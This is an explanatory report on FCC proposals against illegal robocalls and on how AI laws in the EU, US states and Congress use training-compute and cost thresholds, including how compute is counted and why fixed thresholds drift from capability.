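Phone companies already have to take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers, but the FCC has never specified which measures. After the New Hampshire calls, it made Lingo agree to a detailed list of checks, including proof of a business customer's legal name and address and evidence that it had a real website or shop. On 30 April 2026, the agency proposed detailed checks for the whole industry in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). The draft is modelled on the rules that have required banks to verify their customers' identities since the attacks of September 2001.

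Before switching on a phone service, a company would have to collect the customer's name, physical address, government ID number and another phone number. High-volume callers would also have to say why they want the service and give the internet addresses they will call from. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026) adds that companies would have to verify the information, keep it for four years after the customer leaves and check it again if something looks suspicious.

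The FCC has also proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call a phone company lets through after failing to check a customer, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Wants Phone Companies to Verify Every Customer* (2026). Lingo, which settled for $1 million over the 5,000 to 25,000 New Hampshire calls, could have faced fines of $12.5 million to $62.5 million at that rate.

This fine is in effect a charge on each illegal call, and it falls on businesses that the FCC can find. A phone company that earns one cent of profit per call would lose money on a customer if the FCC fined it for more than one in every 250,000 of that customer's calls. Companies would have good reason to check their customers carefully, but they might also turn away lawful but risky ones, such as a new political group that wants to make a million calls in October. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand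 Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), reports that the agency is considering shielding companies from penalties if they use effective AI systems to screen customers and stop illegal calls.

Checking customers achieves little if a dishonest phone company can pass its calls to an honest one. The FCC therefore proposed in May that phone companies also investigate the companies that send them calls. In July, it proposed stricter rules for the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register in which every phone company must describe how it prevents illegal calls. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the register, so removing a company cuts it off from the American network.

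The register holds more than 11,000 filings, and the FCC worries that companies it removes can return under another name. It is considering requiring companies to name everyone who owns at least 10 per cent of the business, disclose investigations from the past five years and give a real place of business instead of a mailbox. It also worries that foreign companies rent a token office or a server in the United States to pass as American.

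On 2 September, the agency proposed a public scorecard to rate phone companies on how well they protect customers from illegal robocalls. Keith (2026), in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*, reports that the agency wants to help people compare companies and encourage the companies to improve. A low score could embarrass a large mobile network, but it would matter less to a small wholesaler that carries calls for other companies and has no public customers.

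These were all requests for comment, and none binds a phone company unless the FCC adopts a final rule. The comment period on customer checks ran until 25 June. The attorneys general also suggested ways to strengthen the register, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. Better records would help them trace illegal callers, whom they can sue under federal law. A call may pass through several companies before it reaches a phone, and a false address for any one of them can stop the trace.

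### The case for anonymous phones

In *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Liu and Quintin (2026) object that phone companies would collect personal information from everyone who wants a number and that unwanted calls would continue. The EFF and 15 other groups then wrote to the FCC. Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026) quotes their argument that someone fleeing an abusive partner should not have to "create a record that leads back to their door" to get a phone. Whistleblowers and journalists also rely on prepaid phones that nobody can trace to them. Others, such as people who are homeless or grew up in foster care, may not have the required documents.

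The groups also doubt that phone companies can keep the records safe. A breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the social security and driving licence numbers of about 77 million people, and one at AT&T in 2024 exposed the call and text records of about 110 million customers. Smaller companies would have to keep the same documents with less money for security.

These breaches also weaken the case that identity checks would work. A criminal who buys a stolen name, address and licence number has most of what the FCC wants phone companies to ask for. The agency has also suggested asking for copies of identity documents, but AI image tools have made convincing copies easier to forge. The checks would probably stop careless offenders and help investigators trace some others, but an organised fraud ring could absorb the cost of false identities.

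The FCC's case is strongest for high-volume callers. A business that wants to make 100,000 calls a day has little claim to hide its identity from its own phone company, and one that gives a false identity can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who buys one prepaid phone. The FCC asked whether prepaid services should have different standards and how it could reduce the risks to privacy, so it could still narrow the proposal.

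### Who bears the burden

The proposals put their costs on different people, and dishonest senders have a different way around each one.

| Approach | Honest people who bear the most | How dishonest senders get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle for every message | Frequent senders and people with slow computers | Hijacking other people's computers |
| Flat charge | Charities, clinics and others who contact many people | Earning more per message than the charge |
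| Attention bond | Strangers with little money or no bank account | Spending a hijacked account's money |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Small phone companies | Renting a real number, or calling through a careless company |
| Identity checks for all customers | People who need anonymity or lack documents | Using stolen or forged identities |
| Stricter register of phone companies | Small phone companies | Registering again under another name |

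If senders are charged for each message or call, the total grows with volume, so someone who makes three calls a week pays almost nothing. An identity check is as much of a burden for that person as for a call centre, and possibly more, since a call centre has staff to handle the paperwork. But when each call is very profitable, a charge fails to deter the caller, while an identity check can still hold them responsible.

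The FCC could get much of the benefit of both by requiring identification only above a certain number of calls. If an anonymous line could place no more than 50 calls a day, an abuse survivor could still buy a phone without showing documents. A caller who wanted to make 100,000 calls a day anonymously would need 2,000 lines. At $10 a month each, the lines would add less than a cent to the cost of a call, too little to stop anyone. But a phone company could easily notice 2,000 new prepaid lines that each made exactly 50 calls every day.

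## Training compute and training cost as triggers in AI law

Laws on advanced AI use training compute, an expensive input, to pick out dangerous models, much as campaign finance law uses spending to pick out influential speakers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Union's AI Act, extra duties generally start at 10²⁵ FLOP. In California, New York and Illinois, they start at 10²⁶. Cheaper chips do not change how many operations it took to train a model, so falling prices affect these thresholds less than they would a dollar threshold. But someone still has to decide which operations count as training, and most of the laws give little guidance.

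### Estimating training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains it on tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

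Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is well above the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is about this size. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

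Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how many operations each performed per second. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The 400-billion-parameter model then takes 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that price and speed, the run costs $45 million, while 10²⁵ FLOP costs $12.5 million and 10²⁶ costs $125 million. Heim considered the price optimistic, and these amounts leave out staff and everything the developer tried before the final run.

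### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim, who studies AI governance, argued for using compute in that article and later expanded the argument in a paper with Leonie Koessler. The argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its performance. More capable models can do more damage, and people use them more widely and rely on them more. Heim acknowledged that the link from compute to risk is the most controversial part of the argument.

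The practical advantages of using compute as a trigger are easier to defend. Compute is a single number that developers can calculate from a model's design or from their hardware records. Developers plan expensive training runs in detail, so they know roughly what the number will be before they start. A law can therefore require them to protect a model from theft during training, before there is a finished model to test. Cloud companies can also see that a customer is using a very large number of chips without seeing the model or its data, which gives regulators a possible source of evidence besides the developer.

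Outsiders without such records have a harder time determining a model's training compute. Heim notes that developers used to publish this figure but now often keep it private for competitive reasons, so the public figures for many well-known models are estimates.

Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable, but training it with less compute would usually make it worse. Heim's point holds for a given training method, but better methods can achieve the same performance with less compute.

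Heim saw compute as a first filter for identifying models that officials should examine more closely, not as the only basis for deciding how a government regulates a model. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to notify someone and run some tests, and the matter can end there. The same mistake is more serious if crossing the compute threshold automatically brings audits and heavy penalties, so the case for using compute is weaker for laws that work this way.

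Heim also criticised the AI Act for listing more efficient hardware as a reason to change its threshold. Better chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper without making the resulting model more capable. If the price of a chip-hour halved, a developer could do twice as much training before reaching a $100 million threshold, while a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still apply to the same models. The drawback of a fixed compute threshold is over-inclusion, since companies with less money could afford to cross it.

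### The executive order and the EU's presumption

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. Companies that were training a model above that threshold, or planning to, had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Heim wrote in April 2024 that one model appeared to have crossed the biological threshold and that no publicly known model had crossed the general one.

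President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, was the first model to pass 10²⁶, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). No released model therefore met the general threshold while the order was in force.

State laws and federal bills on advanced AI kept using the 10²⁶ threshold after the order ended. Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's article that definitions based on such thresholds have no strong technical basis. That is hard to dispute for 10²⁶, because nobody in 2023 could have tested what a model trained with that much compute could do. A rough number is tolerable in a first filter, but legislators have little reason to prefer 10²⁶ to, say, 5 × 10²⁵.

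The EU's lower threshold has a different legal effect. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can rebut the presumption, but it has to show the European Commission that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

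### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers of such models would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

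The bill valued training at the average market price of cloud computing, so the cost test was simply the compute multiplied by a price. In effect, the bill's threshold was whichever of these was larger:

10²⁶ operations, or $100 million / market price per operation

At $1.80 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have cost more than $100 million, so the bill's cost test would have made no difference. If the price fell to 90 cents, $100 million would pay for 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The bill would then not have covered a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, even though the lower price would not have made the model any less capable.

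Cheap production causes the same under-inclusion in campaign finance law, but here legislators had a reason to want it. The cost test would have kept exempting start-ups as large training runs came within their budgets, even though the exempted models would have been as dangerous as those the bill had covered a year or two before.

More broadly, critics argued that without a way to update the threshold, the bill would eventually cover routine development and miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This was partly unfair to the final version, which would have let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027, though not the $100 million figure.

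A legislature that worries more about evasion than about start-ups could let either the cost test or the compute test trigger the law by itself. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends this because developers can trade cost against compute. For example, machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive but takes none. A developer can avoid a law that requires both tests to be met by staying under one threshold, but has to stay under both if either test is enough.

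Separate tests for compute and cost also protect against errors. A developer that pays another company to use its model may not know how many operations that use required, but it has the invoice. This works only if the cost test covers more than SB 1047's did. That bill counted only the cost of computing toward its $100 million threshold, so a payment for human-written data would not have counted.

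### The state laws

California's next attempt, SB 53 (2025), dropped the training cost test. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set and designed for general use, so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The specialised biology models that Executive Order 14110 singled out would generally fall outside this definition.

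SB 53 uses a compute threshold to define which models it covers, so a developer cannot avoid the law's duties by showing that its model performs poorly. The state also cannot apply those duties to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. An earlier version of the bill covered some foundation models below the threshold, but legislators excluded them in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

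The law applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model. This is feasible because the developer can estimate the compute in advance. Every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California therefore uses compute as a first filter, as Heim recommended, but its second filter is the company's size rather than a closer examination of the model.

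New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The Institute for Law & AI describes an early version that covered developers spending at least $100 million on training and required safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. That version also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation provision, and adopted California's language.

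Illinois used the same 10²⁶ threshold in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that most of the obligations again apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or independent audits until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

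John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A transparency duty also suits a crude trigger, since a company covered by mistake loses little by publishing a report.

### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It keeps the 10²⁶-operation threshold but exempts any developer with annual revenue of $50 million or less. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this exemption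 among the draft's main departures from the state laws. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore train a very large model and have no duties under the draft.

In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. The bill removes the exemption, so anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ must publish a transparency report before releasing it and must report critical safety incidents. Further duties depend on revenue and on what the company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Companies that spent at least $1 billion and had more than $50 million in revenue must publish a risk framework and undergo yearly audits. Those that spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire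 a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the bill, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to research and development spending would let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape." At these amounts it should, since $1 billion would pay for eight training runs of 10²⁶ operations on the assumptions used earlier.

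The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and would require it to consider raising them at least every two years. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations proved able to help build a biological weapon, officials would need a new act of Congress to bring similar models under the bill. State laws would be little help, because the bill aims to displace laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

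The table compares the instruments. Its fourth column gives the effect of crossing the compute threshold, along with any money test the law requires for basic coverage.

| Instrument | Compute line (FLOP) | Money test | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Notice to the government and safety test results | Revoked, January 2025 |
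| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million, for any coverage | Safety plan and ability to shut the model down | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California | Enacted |
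| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California, plus audits of large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million for any coverage, and above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Transparency and incident reports | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Development spending of $1 billion or $10 billion, with revenue tests, for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports | In committee |

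### What counts toward the total

The formula for training compute describes one uninterrupted training run, but developers rarely build a model that way. They generate training data with other models, abandon runs that go badly, and later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The definition in the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed counts the first training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant changes to the model. It does not mention data generation or abandoned runs.

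Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that went into the project.
2. Leave out what other people spent on models and data that they released openly.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Let cost and compute each trigger the law independently.
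7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The first principle can decide whether the law applies at all. Suppose a developer's records show the following amounts, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Activity | Amount | Named in Illinois's definition | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
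| Generating training data | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Abandoned training runs | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.2 | No | No |
| Total counted | | 8.5 | 11.0 |

The developer is below the 10²⁶ threshold on the first count and above it on the second. A state lawyer could argue that the activities in Illinois's definition are only examples, and that generating training data is part of training. The EU's AI Act is clearer because its preamble expressly includes the generation of synthetic data.

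A narrow count of training costs can fall far below the real cost. DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Casper and colleagues object that this left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. DeepSeek had disclosed that its figure covered only the official training run, but a law that accepted such figures would encourage developers to move as much work as possible into the categories it exempted.

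The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out abandoned runs and operations that the hardware repeats to save memory. This is arguably reasonable if compute is supposed to indicate capability, since a failed experiment adds nothing to the finished model. Counting failed experiments could give two identical models different totals just because one developer made more mistakes. Casper and colleagues are more worried that developers would relabel useful work as experiments, and they would accept some overcounting to prevent it. Both groups have a stake in the question, since the forum's members would have to obey the rules, and Casper and colleagues have jobs or fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

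Without the exclusion for safety work, a developer just below a threshold might skip a test to avoid crossing it. The exclusion would cover filtering images of child abuse out of the training data and training a model to refuse criminal requests. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, and developers would be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as safety measures. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in the itemised report.

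By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's spending tests expressly count money spent on security and evaluation. A company that had spent $990 million on development could reach the $1 billion threshold by paying $10 million for safety tests. But few companies will ever be that close to the threshold, and the rule saves officials from having to decide which expenses were really for safety.

### Models built on other models

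Developers often start from a model someone else trained. If the law ignored the original training, a company could split one large project into two smaller ones. If the law counted all of that training, it might treat anyone who made a small change to a large model as having built the whole model.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold instead. SB 1047 set fixed thresholds for modifying a covered model of at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost of more than $10 million.

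Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tunes it with 10²³ more. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $125,000. The start-up is far below the EU's threshold for modifications, which would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations here, and below SB 1047's. Casper and colleagues would count only the 10²³ operations, because the start-up got the original model for free.

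The American state laws are harder to apply. Illinois counts the original training run together with the changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." On a literal reading, the start-up's model took slightly more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the start-up is a frontier developer even though it spent only $125,000. On a narrower reading, the definition counts only the computing done by a single developer. The narrower reading better fits a law aimed at the most powerful developers, but the literal one would cover modest further training, which Casper and colleagues point out can substantially change what a highly capable model does. They leave open how regulators should handle a model that was already above the threshold.

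Open models also create a loophole. A developer could train a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, release it openly, and then leave those operations out of the count when it builds the finished product on top of it. Casper and colleagues suggest counting the training compute of anything the same developer released within, for example, the six months before the new project began. They would also treat companies that formally work together as one developer, so that two partners could not each stay below the threshold by doing half the training. Illinois's wording already covers a developer that builds on its own base model, however long it waits, but it does not clearly cover partners that split the training.

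## Why a fixed compute threshold stops tracking capability

Training runs of 10²⁶ operations would not keep producing the same kind of model, even if every law counted operations in the same way. Researchers find better algorithms and data, so a given capability takes less training compute each year. Developers also improve models after the main training run, train them on the outputs of stronger models and let them compute for longer when they answer. A fixed threshold therefore comes to miss some capable models. It also covers a growing number of unremarkable ones, because training budgets are growing.

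### Better algorithms and data

OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model it released in 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Anson Ho gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that produces most of the public estimates of how much compute developers use.

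Let C be the compute a capability needs today and h the number of months it takes for that amount to halve. After t months, the capability needs

C / 2^(t/h)

Suppose a capability now needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, and the halving time h is eight months. A tenfold fall takes log₂ 10 halvings, or about 3.3, so after about 27 months the capability will need only 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price used earlier, the training run would then cost $12.5 million instead of $125 million. Chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate the run would cost about $5 million.

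The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports this figure, which Ho and colleagues (2024) found by comparing 231 language models from that period. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a tenfold fall in compute could take from 15 to 48 months.

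Other estimates are even further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the yearly reduction at 1.6-fold with model size and data fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a 3.5-fold reduction from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, gives the highest figure, sixtyfold, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

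| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 59 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

These estimates measure different things. Gundlach's leaves out gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI's includes only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. That is arguably the right measure for a threshold, because it shows the least compute anyone has needed. But such estimates rest on a handful of models, and Ho notes that the same method has sometimes produced absurd results, including a 30,000-fold yearly reduction. Estimates also vary with the statistical method used. According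 to Ho, the research behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold, tenfold or twentyfold.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to the next 27 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed innovations from a model one at a time to measure each one's contribution. At small scales, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

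According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. Developers can make each change only once. If the paper is right, progress depended heavily on growing budgets and could slow if they stopped growing. However, its experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolated from them to models 100,000 times larger.

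### Post-training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind staff, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. At the time, more compute generally meant a larger model trained on more data, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to capability.

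OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, weakened the connection between training compute and capability. It works through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with additional compute equal to less than 10 per cent of what GPT-4o's pre-training took. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult competition mathematics.

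Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the additional training would have raised the total to at most 4.2 × 10²⁵, which barely changes the model's position relative to any threshold. Post-training accounts for only part of the improvement, because o1 was also allowed to compute for longer when it answered.

Post-training can also use a lot of compute for little benefit. xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training it. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the model's performance does not seem to have improved much as a result. An operation in post-training can therefore add much more capability than one in pre-training, or much less, but a threshold on total compute counts them equally.

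Total training compute can fall from one model generation to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation transfers some of the capability of a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and was trained with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. A regulator that counts only the compute used to train the student leaves out most of the compute that made it capable.

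A more recent example involves the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that about 4 billion tokens of its output are enough to distil it. By the formula for training compute, training a student with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, not counting the compute used to pre-train the student. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. A student of this size scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 per cent.

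Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would cause the opposite error. The smallest student in that family, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 per cent. If training its teacher had taken 10²⁶ operations, counting them would put this weak model in the same class as the most powerful ones. A student's developer also may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, particularly if another company owns the teacher. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models, but Anthropic generally does not publish how much compute it used to train those models.

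Ho expects distillation to cut a developer's compute needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold, and by much more on narrow tasks. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad capabilities. Student models also tend to be weak at recalling facts.

Synthetic data can also weaken the link between compute and capability. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained largely on text that GPT-4o helped write, and generating that text took compute equal to about 25 per cent of phi-4's pre-training total. Even if a law counts that compute, 10²² operations used to generate excellent exercises may improve a model more than 10²³ used to train it on ordinary web pages, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two.

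### Ord's two kinds of inference

Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses when it answers or acts. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes inference at deployment, when the model serves users, from inference during training, when the developer uses a model's outputs to train another model or a better version of the same one.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017, used compute for both training and search. At each move, the system ran its neural network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what this search would choose, which improved the network and, in turn, the search. After 40 days, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same trained network had a rating of 3,055. A threshold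 based on training compute would treat the two versions the same, even though one played like a strong professional and the other played far better than any human.

Language models can similarly improve by writing longer chains of reasoning or attempting a problem many times. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in inference (four tenfold steps) would match an 81-fold (3⁴) to 10,000-fold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could then match one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Ord's example falls within this range, at 10²⁷. The upper end is doubtful because improvements often level off after a few tenfold steps.

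Inference at deployment also changes who pays. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times as much computing costs $100. That is far too expensive for routine customer service but a trivial expense for someone who needs one difficult answer, such as a step in making a biological weapon. The same model can therefore be fairly harmless in most users' hands but dangerous in a few. The supply of computing for such work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

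Inference during training causes less trouble for thresholds because it can count toward the total. If a developer runs a model at great length to produce training data, the EU's definition includes those operations, which makes the new model more likely to cross the threshold. Ord argues, however, that a company could repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle with a language model and greatly improve it before anyone outside knew, since the EU's duties begin only when a company puts the model on the market. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that other legal scholars read the AI Act as covering most internal use too. It is also unclear whether the cycle would work as well for language models as it did for Go, where the rules settle who has won.

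Ord would keep compute thresholds. Models trained with the most compute also benefit from more inference, so they are still likely to be the most capable. He wants regulators to test models with as much inference as users could realistically buy. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference into account.

### Errors in both directions

A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some tests within months of o1's release, but it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's guess for o1 is ten times higher, which puts o1 above the threshold. Inflection-2, a model from 2023, took 10²⁵ FLOP, right at the threshold, although Epoch AI counts it among the lower-performing models of that size. A regulator going by compute alone would look more closely at Inflection-2 than at R1.

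Larger budgets will push many more ordinary models over the threshold. Since 2020, compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. The researchers then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would follow roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

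| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

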